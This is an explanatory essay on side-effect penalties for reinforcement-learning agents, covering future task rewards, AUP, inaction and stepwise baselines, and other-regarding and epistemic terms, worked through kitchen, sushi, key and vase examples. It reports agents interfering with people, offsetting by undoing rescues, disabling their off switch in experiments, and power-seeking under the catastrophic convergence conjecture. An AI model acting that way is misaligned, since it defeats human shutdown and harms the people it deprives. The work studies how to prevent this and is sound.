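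In Cookies, the next agent wants to bake, and preheating the oven takes two steps, turning it on and waiting. The acting agent doesn't need the oven but turns it on, which takes one step and saves the next agent two. Both terms lead it to do this because both agents would benefit equally from a hot oven. Turning on the oven also depends on the acting agent being certain about the next task. If the next agent wanted to bake only with probability $p$, the expected saving would be $2p$ steps, and at equal weights turning on the oven would be worthwhile only if $p$ were above one half.

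Alamdari and colleagues designed the scenarios to illustrate how their method behaves, so the self-regarding term falling short in two out of four doesn't show how often it would do so in real kitchens. In the workshop version, they report running each experiment ten times, but the environments contain no chance events, so the repeats only check that the agent learns the same behaviour each time. The scenarios are better read as worked examples that establish a mechanism, and in Peanut the mechanism is plain enough that a larger experiment would add little.

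### Six agents and one doll

A second experiment changes only the starting place. Six agents share a space, each with its own entrance. Each agent's task is to play with the same doll, put it somewhere for the next agent, and leave through the entrance it came in by. Every step carries a penalty of 1. Agent 1 is the learner, and the others come in separately. Alamdari and colleagues worked out where agent 1 would leave the doll under each reward.

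| Reward | Where agent 1 leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Nowhere, because it takes the doll away |
| Self-regarding term | At its own entrance |
| Other-regarding, expected return | As close as possible to most of the agents |
| Other-regarding, worst case | Where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Other-regarding, losses only | Where it found the doll |

With the self-regarding term, agent 1 leaves the doll behind, which is better than taking it away, but leaves it where it would suit agent 1 if agent 1 came back. Agent 1 considers the right task and is no stronger or better informed than the other agents, but it enters by a different door. The loss-only version leaves the doll alone because moving it would make agent 6 worse off.

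The other-regarding term had a weight of 10 in the published paper and 5 in the workshop version. The outcomes were the same, so the placements do not depend on one carefully chosen number.

The earlier bound suggests which agents would be safe. If two entrances are $d$ steps apart and nothing blocks the way, the walk to any given spot is at most $d$ steps longer from one than from the other. Each agent has to walk to the doll and back, so their values differ by at most $2d$, and the neighbour's loss exceeds agent 1's by at most $4d$. Agents who enter near agent 1 therefore do nearly as well as agent 1, but the bound gives no such assurance for those who enter on the far side.

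### A rival without a baseline

Unlike the published future task reward, the self-regarding alternative in these experiments has no baseline and is given the next agent's task in advance. Both differences affect the comparison.

Without a baseline, agent 1 earns reward for improving its own prospects, so it carries the doll home. If its reward were capped at what it could have achieved from the initial state, it would gain nothing by moving the doll closer to its own door, but it would have no reason not to, because both places would be worth the same to it. The cap would also remove the favour in Cookies, but it would make no difference in Peanut, where cleaning the kitchen already restores everything the acting agent could do at the start.

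Not knowing the next task can protect people in a way that the rival's knowledge of it does not. Krakovna and colleagues tell their agent only that the goal state is drawn uniformly from the possible states. Suppose that the agent's description of the kitchen records whether there are traces of peanut. Many of the possible goals are then kitchens without traces. An agent that leaves traces behind is two steps further from all of those goals than if it had done nothing. With a discount factor below 1, this lowers its reward whether or not the agent itself has an allergy, and if that reward has a high enough weight, the agent will disinfect the kitchen.

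By the same reasoning, the agent would return the salt to its original shelf and leave the doll where it found it. These predictions come from the formula, not from an experiment, and they assume the agent's description of the world includes the relevant facts. Still, they limit what we can conclude from the kitchen results, which show that an agent can fail a person whose task it knows if it judges that task by its own abilities. We can't conclude that the future task reward with a baseline would have failed the allergic cook.

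In these examples, drawing from all possible goals and using a baseline leads the agent to put everything back the way it would have been. This helps the short cook if the salt was originally on a low shelf. It works without comparing anyone's abilities, as long as the original arrangement suited the people who use the kitchen.

### When the agent knows more than the owner

Restoring the physical world is not always enough, because an agent can also affect what people know and believe. Klassen and colleagues describe these effects as *epistemic side effects*. In one of their examples, someone changes your password and you no longer know how to get into your account.

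A software assistant might change the password on the owner's account while carrying out a security update. The assistant knows the new password, so it can open the account as easily as before, and a self-regarding term that covers this task does not fall. But the owner has lost access. If the update required a new password, changing it back would not solve the problem. The assistant should tell the owner the new password, but doing so changes nothing about the account itself. A goal state that records only the account and its password is equally easy to reach whether or not the owner knows the password, so a draw over all such states gives the assistant no reason to tell the owner.

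A term that values the agent's own future return can account for the agent's own ignorance. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and then no longer knows exactly where they are. If the robot might need those things later, its expected return drops. An action affects the agent's return and other people's differently when one party knows something the other does not.

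To deal with other people's knowledge, Klassen and colleagues adapt the other-regarding term. An ordinary value function $V(s)$ doesn't work for someone who sees only part of the world, because that person's actions depend on what they have observed and not directly on the true state. They therefore use $V(h,s)$, the return a person can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they have made the observations $h$ so far. When the robot finishes, it receives its task reward plus

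$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb E_{V\sim P}\big[V(h,s')\big]$$

If the person saw nothing of what the robot did, $h$ is empty, and the person acts on whatever they believed before.

The experiments test this in a gridworld kitchen with two cupboards. The robot sees everything, while the human cannot see inside closed cupboards or watch the robot work. One version of the term in the comparison assumes that the human can see everything too. Its assumptions about the human's task and physical abilities are correct, and only its assumption about what the human knows is wrong. The table shows how much reward the human lost in each experiment because of the robot's actions.

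| Experiment | Task reward alone | Human's value, as if the human saw everything | Human's value, given what the human can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Human needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Human needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C. As A, but the human checks only one cupboard | Task impossible | 0 | 0 |
| D. Wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E. Expired food in a cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

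In the first three experiments, the robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from the other, cooks, and puts everything away. With the task reward alone, it puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is faster. If it assumes that the human can see everything, it puts everything in the right-hand cupboard, which is closer for a human who knows where to look. Only the version that takes the human's knowledge into account returns each item to its original place, which takes the robot four extra steps. The robot does not know whether the human will want dishes or utensils, and in experiment C it also misjudges how persistently the human will search. Returning things to where the human expects them works in all three cases.

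In D, the quickest route knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign. A human who could see that the floor was wet would not need the sign, so the full-knowledge version gives the robot no reason to take two steps to go around it. The real human can't see this and slips. In E, a true belief leads to harm. If the robot leaves a cupboard open, the human sees food inside, doesn't realise it has expired, eats it and gets sick. Closing the door takes one step.

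The results for D and E show that getting the person's task and body right is not enough. When the robot made the wrong assumption about the human's knowledge, the human did as badly as when the robot ignored them. But these results come from a very small world, in which Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand. The robot also avoids causing a false belief only if the belief would lower the human's return, so this reward does not protect someone who objects to being deceived even harmlessly.

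One approach falls between the two families of terms. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith suggest that a robot could estimate the human's value functions by simulating the human. The robot would sample possible reward functions, learn to pursue each one using only what the human can observe, and see how well it does. This requires the robot and the human to have equivalent actions available, and the robot to know what the human can observe. The robot would tell you your new password because it no longer treats its own knowledge as yours, but it might still put the salt on a top shelf you can't reach because it still treats its own abilities as yours.

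### Counting configurations

The first condition concerned tasks. Krakovna and colleagues hoped to reduce the hard problem of defining side effects to the simpler one of defining possible future tasks, and the uniform draw is the simplest definition.

Suppose a robot can occupy 50 positions in a room, and a vase in the room is either intact or broken. This gives 100 states and therefore 100 goals. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, a goal counts as 1 if the robot can still reach it and 0 if it can't. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 100 goals, including the 50 in which the vase is broken. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only those 50, and the average falls from 1 to 0.5.

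The term measures how many configurations the robot can still reach, regardless of whether anyone cares about them. The 50 lost goals are all of the form "the robot stands at position 17 and the vase is intact", so the penalty that looks sensible for breaking a vase would be just as large if the object were a dry leaf that crumbles underfoot.

Suppose the room contains both a vase and a leaf, which makes 200 states. Going around the leaf takes the robot two extra steps, and going around the vase takes six. Each step reduces the robot's reward by 1, and β is 10.

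| What the robot destroys | Extra steps | Share of goals still reachable | 10 × share − steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| The leaf | 6 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The vase | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The robot takes needless care to walk around the leaf but breaks the vase on the same trip. Both errors happen because the term gives the two objects the same weight.

Any weight above 12 would save the vase, and a designer who follows Krakovna and colleagues in choosing the highest workable weight may well go above that. The robot would then also make long detours around leaves, which is annoying but safe. A high weight doesn't help when the robot has to destroy either the vase or the leaves, for instance because they lie side by side in a narrow passage. Half the goals remain either way, whatever β is, so the robot breaks the vase if that saves a single step.

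The count also depends on how the designer describes the world, and describing damage in more detail can make the damage look smaller. Suppose that, in the room with only the vase, the description now records how the shards lie on the floor, and that the robot can push them between nine arrangements. There are then 50 states with an intact vase and 450 with a broken one. Breaking the vase removes 50 of the 500 goals, so the average falls only to 0.9. With β at 10, that is a loss of 1 instead of 5, and the robot would no longer take even a two-step detour to save the vase.

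The robot also overlooks harm to other people from changes that it can reverse. Such changes delay the robot by at most the time it would need to undo them, even if nobody else could undo them.

In practice, the goals are not sampled quite uniformly either. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agents estimate the term from a sample of ten goals at a time. The version that estimates values with a neural network draws these goals from a store of 100 states the agent has already encountered, so a state that only a person can bring about gets into the store only if the agent has come across it.

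Krakovna and colleagues expect simple goals to cover many more complicated ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can later do a task that needs both. This is a fair defence of the range of tasks, but it does not address how much weight each one gets. If the robot can save only one of several things, it needs to know which matters most.

Random goals have also worked better in experiments than the leaf example might suggest. Turner and colleagues trained AUP agents with 20 random reward functions in two gridworlds, where the side effect to avoid was pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or bumping into a person who paces back and forth. In both worlds the AUP agent did far better than an ordinary agent on a reward function that penalised the side effect, although it had never seen that function. These worlds contain little else that an agent could spoil,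 so almost any measure of lost possibilities will register the side effect. A real kitchen contains many other things, like the leaf, that an agent could spoil.

In the same paper, Turner and colleagues scored both agents on 1,000 new random reward functions, each of which took effect after ten steps. The AUP agent did better on 78% of them in the world with the crate, but on only 49% in the world with the person, where the median difference was close to zero. They are unsure why the two worlds differ. One explanation may be that a crate stuck in a corner limits what an agent can do later, whereas bumping into a person hardly limits it. If so, scoring an agent on random goals is a poor way to find out whether it hurts people.

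Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that both AUP and the future task reward still need somebody to specify which tasks the agent might want to do. They argue that such measures need some notion of an effect's value, since its size alone does not determine whether it is good, bad or neutral. Their general formula gives each source of value its own weight, and AUP is the special case in which all the weights are equal. A designer could use those weights to make the vase count for more than the leaf.

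Krakovna and colleagues make a similar suggestion for future work, which is to learn the distribution of tasks from human feedback. That would deal with the leaf but not, by itself, with the allergy, because the acting agent in Peanut already knew exactly which task came next and still judged the kitchen by what it could cook there itself.

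## When other people act while the agent works

In the kitchen experiments, the next cook comes in only after the robot has finished. But at dinner time, people eat, drink and throw things away while the robot is still working, and using up almost anything makes some future task impossible. An agent rewarded for still being able to do future tasks therefore has a reason to interfere, for example by taking a sandwich away before a student eats it.

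The plain future task reward depends on whether the sandwich is still there, not on who removed it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna warned that the same incentive could lead an agent to take control of its environment to keep it stable and prevent people from closing off options.

### A definition of interference

Krakovna and colleagues make the idea of interference precise by removing the task. They set the task reward to zero, keep only the auxiliary reward, and ask whether any policy does better than the baseline policy $\pi'$, such as doing nothing. From the initial state $s_0$, a policy $\pi$ is then worth

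$$W_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\Big]$$

There is an *interference incentive* if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ has $W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0)>W_{\pi'}(s_0)$. When the agent has no task, the auxiliary reward is its only reason to depart from the baseline.

Their smallest example has two states, which we can picture as a full milk carton ($x_0$) and an empty one ($x_1$). Under the baseline, a student drinks the milk, so the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and stays there. The agent can instead keep the world in $x_0$ by holding on to the carton. Each state is also a possible future goal, with probabilities $q_0$ and $q_1$. From $x_0$, the full-carton goal has value 1, and the empty-carton goal has value $\gamma$ because it is one step away. From $x_1$, the empty-carton goal has value 1 and the full-carton goal has value 0.

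The first step pays the same amount $r_0$ either way. After that, the future task reward adds $(1-\gamma)\beta$ times the average value at every step, and the totals are

$$W_{\pi'}(x_0)=r_0+\gamma\beta\,q_1$$

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(x_0)=r_0+\gamma\beta\,(q_0+\gamma q_1)$$

Holding on to the milk is better whenever

$$q_0>(1-\gamma)\,q_1$$

The agent loses nothing on the first goal but reaches the second goal one step later. At $\gamma=0.99$, the incentive disappears only if an empty carton is at least a hundred times as likely to be the next goal as a full one. If both goals are equally likely, the incentive always exists.

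### A reference agent that did nothing

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that followed the baseline policy. When the agent reaches state $s_T$ after $T$ steps, the method computes the state $s'_T$ that the baseline would have led to in the same number of steps. It then draws a future task and imagines two agents pursuing it by the best route, one from $s_T$ and the other from $s'_T$. If one reaches the goal first, it waits, and the task gives a reward of 1 only when both are there.

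Let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps that task $i$ takes from state $s$. Both agents have arrived after the larger of their two numbers, so the task is worth

$$V_i^*(s_T,s'_T)=\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}\big]$$

In a deterministic world, where nothing happens by chance, this is the lower of the two ordinary values:

$$V_i^*(s_T,s'_T)=\min\big(V_i^*(s_T),\,V_i^*(s'_T)\big)$$

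If the student would have eaten the sandwich anyway, the reference agent can never do a task that needs it, so the acting agent gets no reward for saving it. If the acting agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived, it can no longer do tasks that need the vase, while the reference agent still can, so the acting agent loses reward.

The proof that this works in a deterministic world needs only one inequality. The larger of the two numbers is at least $N_i(s'_T)$, and $\gamma$ is below 1, so no policy can earn more than $\gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}$ for task $i$. An agent that follows the baseline is in $s'_T$ and earns exactly this maximum. Summing over all tasks and steps gives $W_\pi(s_0)\le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$ for every policy $\pi$.

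The theorem covers only an agent without a task. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out to Krakovna that the theorem identifies a best policy but doesn't constrain how the auxiliary reward ranks the other policies, and one of them may become the best once the agent has a task. Krakovna agreed that this matters and had no good answer.

A second milk example shows what can go wrong. A fridge holds two identical cartons, and by default the student drinks one and leaves the other. The robot uses one carton to make soup. If the student then drinks the other, no milk is left, and the robot loses reward for every goal that needs milk. The robot can recover that reward by taking the student's carton, provided that its description of the kitchen includes the number of cartons but not who has had a drink. The robot needs the first carton for the soup, but it takes the second only to restore its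 auxiliary reward.

### When chance decides what people do

The proof no longer applies if the world is random. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent standing still in a room when a visitor walks in. The visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the visitor from knocking it over, and it should not break the vase itself when the visitor leaves it intact.

However, chance events happen independently in the agent's world and the reference agent's world. Suppose a task needs the vase, and ignore discounting. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives with probability 0.9 in each world, so the probability that both agents can do the task is 0.81. If the agent keeps the visitor away from the vase, that probability rises to 0.9. The agent therefore has an incentive to guard the vase, even with a baseline.

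Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving both worlds the same random seed, the number a simulator uses to generate chance events. The visitor then does the same thing in both, and the probability is 0.9 whether or not the agent stands guard. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, where nobody can rerun the evening with the agent switched off.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment for side effects, uses the whole distribution of outcomes under inaction as its baseline. This takes a lot of computation, and the paper recommends it mainly for scoring an agent at the end of an episode (one complete run of a task). Two distributions can also match when the individual cases differ. For example, a robot that always stopped the visitor but broke the vase itself one time in ten would leave as many broken vases as a robot that did nothing.

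People also react to the agent, so its presence alone may change what happens next. Lindner and colleagues describe the difficulty in environments that are highly sensitive to the agent's actions. Almost any action makes the world differ greatly from the inaction baseline, so an agent with a high penalty weight does nothing, while one with a weight low enough to let it act may cause real harm that the penalty cannot distinguish from the many other changes that follow.

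### The Sushi test

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a gridworld that isolates interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent's task is only to reach a goal square, but it can push the dish off the belt on its way.

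In the 2020 version, the route that disturbs the sushi is longer than the direct one, so an agent without an auxiliary reward leaves the sushi alone. Krakovna and colleagues counted how often each trained agent interfered. The exact agents computed the future task reward from a full table of states, while the approximate agents estimated it with a neural network.

| Auxiliary reward | Interference per episode |
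|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Future task reward without baseline, exact | 1 |
| Future task reward with baseline, exact | 0 |
| Future task reward without baseline, approximate | 0.64 |
| Future task reward with baseline, approximate | 0.05 |

Krakovna and colleagues ran the same agents in several gridworlds where only the agent changes anything, and there the baseline did not affect the number of side effects. The agents also did not need a perfect model of inaction. They learned from experience what happens when they stand still, and assumed nothing changes in states where they had not tried it.

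An agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state also left the sushi alone, but only because the belt moves on whatever the agent does, so the agent had already lost that reward.

The 2018 experiments show that the choice of baseline matters. When Krakovna and colleagues compared each state with the starting state, agents with two measures of lost ability took the sushi off the belt. When they used inaction as the baseline instead, the agents behaved almost perfectly. Turner and colleagues found the same in a gridworld where a pallet moves towards a person. The version of AUP with the starting state as its baseline blocked the pallet, and the versions with an inaction baseline did not.

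All these tests are deterministic, so they check the case the proof already covers. The diner neither reaches for the plate nor objects when the agent moves it, so the experiments don't show how an agent would treat a person who responds.

### The start of the episode or the previous step

A baseline of doing nothing can begin at different times. The future task reward's baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. AUP uses a *stepwise* baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing now, given everything it has done so far.

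The stepwise baseline is partly meant to prevent a behaviour called *offsetting*. Suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. If the default is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase would be broken, so the intact vase keeps counting as a deviation. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty. Some agents in the 2018 experiments did this. With a stepwise baseline, the rescued vase becomes part of the new default, so the agent has no penalty to remove by putting it back.

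The other reason is that an action puts the world on a new default course, including how others respond to it, as Alexander Turner explained in a separate interview with AXRP. If people dislike what an agent did and step in, the comparison should include their response.

Krakovna and colleagues argue against the stepwise baseline with an example about a door. An agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase in the house. Stepwise methods usually look for such delayed damage by simulating what follows if the agent does nothing further. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. By the next step, the default outcome already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it.

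Say that losing the vase lowers the agent's average ability by 5. The penalties for the trip are then:

| Comparison | Door left open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| With inaction since the start, measured once at the end | 5 | 0 |
| With the previous step, losses only | 5 | 5 |
| With the previous step, gains and losses alike (AUP) | 5 | 10 |

AUP does worst because it also penalizes gains in what the agent can do, such as when closing the door saves a vase that was about to break. Turner raised this problem in the AXRP interview and conceded that the stepwise baseline cannot distinguish people correcting the agent from wind blowing through a door.

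Filan asked Turner about two possible fixes. The designer could specify which parts of the world are other agents whose choices deserve respect, or could distinguish the effects the agent was asked to produce from those it produced along the way. Turner thought either might work well enough in practice, but neither would solve the problem cleanly, and expected both to become messy and exploitable in edge cases.

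Krakovna favoured the stepwise baseline in the 2018 paper, but in the 2020 paper she recommends measuring from the start and relying on the task reward to discourage bad offsetting. If the agent is rewarded for every moment the vase is intact, and not just for the rescue, it has a reason to keep the vase off the belt. This works for a vase, but Filan objected on AXRP that a useful achievement has consequences nobody can list. If an agent cures a disease, it changes the lives of everyone who recovers, and all of those changes count as deviation from a baseline without the cure.

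Measuring from the start also suits short tasks better than long ones. Krakovna noted in the same interview that the world in which an agent never acted becomes less and less relevant if the agent works continuously. After a year with a robot cook, a household will have changed its shopping and mealtimes. Compared with a house that never had a robot, these changes look like side effects, even though the residents chose them. Krakovna suggested restarting the baseline whenever the agent completes a subtask, but called this ad hoc and found none of the existing baselines satisfying.

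Doing nothing may not be a sensible default. In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash.

### Counting the diner

The published other-regarding reward does not cover the Sushi test, because in Alamdari and colleagues' model the others act only after the agent has finished. Below, we calculate what their formulas would imply if the diner ate while the agent was still working, without testing this in an experiment.

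Suppose the sushi is worth 10 to the diner. As the robot passes, it can leave the dish alone, put it on a counter or throw it away, all with equal effort. If it leaves the dish alone, the diner has eaten by the time the robot finishes. If it puts the dish on the counter, the diner waits for the robot to go and then fetches the dish, which takes two steps that each subtract 1 from the diner's return. There is no discounting, and the caring coefficient is 1.

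| What the term counts | Leave the sushi | Put it on the counter | Throw it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's future return when the robot finishes | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| The same, losses only, against the initial state | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| The same, losses only, against the robot doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything the diner receives from the start | 10 | 8 | 0 |

With the published expected-return formula, the robot takes the sushi away from the diner even though its reward includes the diner's return. The formula covers only future return, so it includes sushi still on the counter but not a meal the diner has already enjoyed.

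The loss-only version has the same fault. In the initial state, the diner's expected future return is 10. When the diner eats undisturbed, it drops to 0, and the robot receives a penalty of 10 for a drop that it did not cause and that is not really a loss. Moving the dish reduces the penalty to 2, which gives the robot an incentive to interfere. Comparing instead with what would have happened without the robot removes this incentive, but it also lets the robot throw the sushi away without penalty.

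The last row also adds the diner's rewards as they arrive. The robot then leaves the sushi alone without needing a baseline, because eating counts as a gain for the diner. A term that covers only the robot's own future tasks can register eating only as the disappearance of some sushi. If the diner follows a fixed policy, a single-agent algorithm is still enough.

Even with this repair, the initial state is still a poor reference. Suppose the sum also includes a cook who could later use the fish in a dish worth 12 to them. If the diner eats the sushi, the cook's value falls from 12 to 0, and the loss-only version penalizes the robot for it. Leaving the sushi alone scores 10, from the diner, while hiding it for the cook scores 12. The robot therefore takes the diner's food to prevent a loss that the diner, not the robot, was about to cause. If the reference is instead what would happen if the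 robot did nothing, the diner eats the sushi and the cook has nothing to lose, so hiding it scores 0 and leaving it scores 10.

The expected-return version would also hide the dish, since 12 is more than 10, but that version is meant to reward the robot for increasing the total. The loss-only version is meant to penalize the robot only for the harm it does, and it fails to do that when the initial state is its reference.

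When several agents act together, it can also be unclear who caused a loss. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) studies effects that arise only from agents' joint actions, and uses a supervising process to assign penalties. Suppose two robots each leave a trolley in a corridor, and it takes both trolleys to block it. If we judge each robot by what would have happened if it had done nothing, each is responsible for the entire blockage. If one trolley is enough to block the corridor, the same comparison penalizes neither robot, because the other's trolley would still have blocked it.

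### Help that nobody asked for

With a baseline, the future task reward gives the agent no reward for a favour such as preheating the oven in Cookies, and AUP penalises any such gain. Among the terms that value other agents' future return, expected return and the worst case can both reward favours, while the loss-only version rewards the agent only for making up a loss.

AUP penalises gains because people may switch an agent off while it works. An agent that disables its off switch can do more than it could after a shutdown, so penalising only losses does not discourage it from doing so. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues found that, with an inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. The researchers add that penalising every change can also discourage an agent from making changes people want.

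A rescue is the hardest case for a term that discourages change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* tests this case in a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who fell in. The agent must reach a goal, and smashing vats can shorten its path. The experiment adds a self-regarding penalty, an other-regarding term, or both. The other-regarding term puts the agent in the trapped person's place and draws on the agent's own experience of being stuck in a vat. The table gives results for the two simplest layouts.

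| Reward | Person rescued, when one is in the vat | Vats left intact, when nobody is |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 98.7% | 3.8% |
| Task and self-regarding penalty | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| Task and other-regarding term | 100% | 0.7% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.2% |

With the task reward alone, the agent rescued the person by accident, because the vat stood in its way. The self-regarding penalty almost eliminated these rescues, because breaking the vat reduces what the agent can do later and the penalty gives no weight to the person inside. The other-regarding term by itself led to a rescue every time but gave the agent no reason to spare an empty vat.

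In the two more complicated layouts that had both a trapped person and other vats to spare, adding the penalty to the other-regarding term hardly changed how many vats survived. About 50% survived with or without it in one layout, and 52% against 56% in the other. The penalty clearly helped only where nobody needed rescuing. The trapped person never moves in any layout, so although the agent had to notice someone in trouble, it never had to work around someone with plans of their own.

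## When one agent's gain is another's loss

A dirty pan or a broken vase leaves nearly everyone worse off, often including the agent. But when only one person can hold a tool at a time, an agent that keeps it gains and everyone else loses. The robot that kept holding the screwdriver after finishing its repair gained this way, as did agent 1 when it carried the doll to its own entrance.

### One key

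In a hypothetical example, a dormitory has one laundry room key, normally kept in a cabinet. A robot needed the key for its task and still has it. Somebody will have washing to do later, and that task is worth 10 to whoever has the key. Fetching the key from the cabinet takes two steps, and returning it takes one because the cabinet door has a slot. Each step carries a penalty of 1.

With the key in the cabinet, the later task is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to both the robot and Ana. If the robot keeps the key, the task is worth 10 to the robot and 0 to Ana, who can't get in. The table shows the robot's score from this point on if the added term has a weight of 1. Step penalties replace discounting here, so the first two rows simplify the future task reward.

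| Added term | Keep the key | Return the key | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future task reward, plain | 10 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Keep |
| Future task reward, ignoring gains over the start | 8 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Keep |
| AUP, compared with the start | −2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Return |
| AUP, compared with doing nothing for one step | 0 | −2 − 1 = −3 | Keep |
| Ana's future return | 0 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Return |

The plain future task reward gives the robot 2 extra for hoarding the key, which also saves it a step. Ignoring gains removes the extra reward, but the robot still keeps the key, because its own ability counts as 8 either way and returning the key takes an extra step. Raising the weight to β doesn't help, because the total is then 8β for keeping the key and 8β − 1 for returning it.

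AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Keeping the key raises the robot's ability from 8 to 10 compared with the start, and the penalty of 2 outweighs the step needed to return the key. But the penalty doesn't measure Ana's loss. If fetching the key takes $f$ steps, the robot gains $f$ by keeping it and Ana loses $10-f$, so making the key easier to fetch increases Ana's loss while weakening the robot's incentive to return it. Suppose the dormitory moves the cabinet so that fetching takes one step. Ana's loss rises from 8 to 9, but the robot's penalty falls from 2 to 1, which is no longer enough to make it return the key.

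The comparison with doing nothing for one step is the one in the original definition of AUP, where Turner and colleagues set the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ to

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i$ is the agent's Q-value for the $i$-th auxiliary goal. They also divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue those goals, which the table leaves out to keep the rows comparable. Once the robot has the key, doing nothing means keeping it. Returning it lowers the robot's ability from 10 to 8, which gives a penalty of 2, and a higher penalty weight makes the robot less likely to return it.

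The same penalty would have discouraged the robot from picking up a key it did not need, since each of the two steps towards the key raises its ability by 1. The problem arises when the task gives the robot a good reason to take the key. Turner and colleagues explain that comparing with the start assumes that the initial arrangement suits people, while the stepwise comparison assumes that the world keeps readjusting to the agent's actions so that it suits them. Nothing readjusts in the dormitory, so once the robot has the key, the stepwise comparison treats that as the new baseline.

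The penalty also depends on how far ahead the comparison extends. Suppose Ana will come by in a few minutes to put the key back in the cabinet, and the robot can prevent this by hiding it. If the comparison covers only one step, the robot could still hide the key after doing nothing, so hiding it now changes nothing and incurs no penalty. If the comparison is long enough to include Ana's visit, the robot ends up with 8 by doing nothing and 10 by hiding the key, so the penalty for hiding it is 2.

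Turner and colleagues describe this problem for an off switch. With an auxiliary reward for staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1, while comparing with actually being shut down would make it $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 in their experiments. The version of AUP that looked only one step ahead failed their off-switch test.

If the reward includes Ana's return, the robot gives the key back whenever the weight on her return is above one eighth. The robot might also be the next to do laundry, with probability $p$. If the term counts whoever comes next, keeping the key is worth $10p$ and returning it is worth 7, so the robot keeps the key only if it is at least 70% likely to be the next user, which seems about right for a considerate housemate.

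AUP measured from the start gives the same result as that last row of the table without using any information about Ana. If this worked generally, a designer could protect people by limiting what the agent gains, without having to find out what anyone wants.

### Why limiting one agent might protect the others

Keys, money and space help with almost any goal, so an agent whose goals differ from ours has a reason to take them from us. According to Turner's *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, this is why goals that differ from ours tend to lead to catastrophe. If the reward penalises an agent for becoming more able to achieve goals, the agent has less reason to take these things.

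Amodei and colleagues had already considered penalising an agent's *empowerment*, which measures how much its actions can influence what it will later observe, regardless of its goals. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. AUP instead measures how well the agent could pursue particular goals.

Either way, the argument needs a link between the agent's abilities and other people's. Stavrianos, in a research project that Turner mentored, proved one for *constant-sum* games, where the players' rewards add up to the same total $c$ whatever happens. Each player has a goal drawn at random. A player's power is the most that player could expect to get, on average over those goals, given how the others play:

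$$\text{Power}_i=\mathbb E_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\,\mathbb E\big[r_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\big]\Big]$$

Here $t_i$ is the player's goal, $a_i$ the action, $r_i$ the player's reward and $\sigma_{-i}$ the strategies of everyone else. By the theorem, the players' powers add up to at least $c$, and to exactly $c$ only in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. This is because the most each player could get is at least what that player does get, and the amounts they do get add up to $c$.

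Suppose Ana and Ben both want a key that is worth 10 to whoever gets up first, and they toss a coin if they get up at the same time. If both plan to sleep in, either could be sure of getting the key by setting an alarm, so each has a power of 10 and the total is 20. If both set alarms, neither can do better than a coin toss, so each has a power of 5 and the total is 10. The total is lower because neither person is making a mistake that the other could exploit.

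Stavrianos uses *power-scarcity* to mean the general tendency for one player's gain in power to come at another's expense. In an equilibrium of a constant-sum game, capping the robot's power at $k$ leaves $c-k$ for the others. The cap protects them only as a group, since all of that power could go to Ben.

The theorem also makes AUP look a little better in the key example. The robot's starting value of 8 assumed that the key would still be in the cabinet. If somebody else would have taken it half the time, the starting value is only 4, and keeping the key raises the robot's ability by 6 instead of 2. So when people compete for something, an agent that predicts the competition correctly will count more of what it gains by shutting them out.

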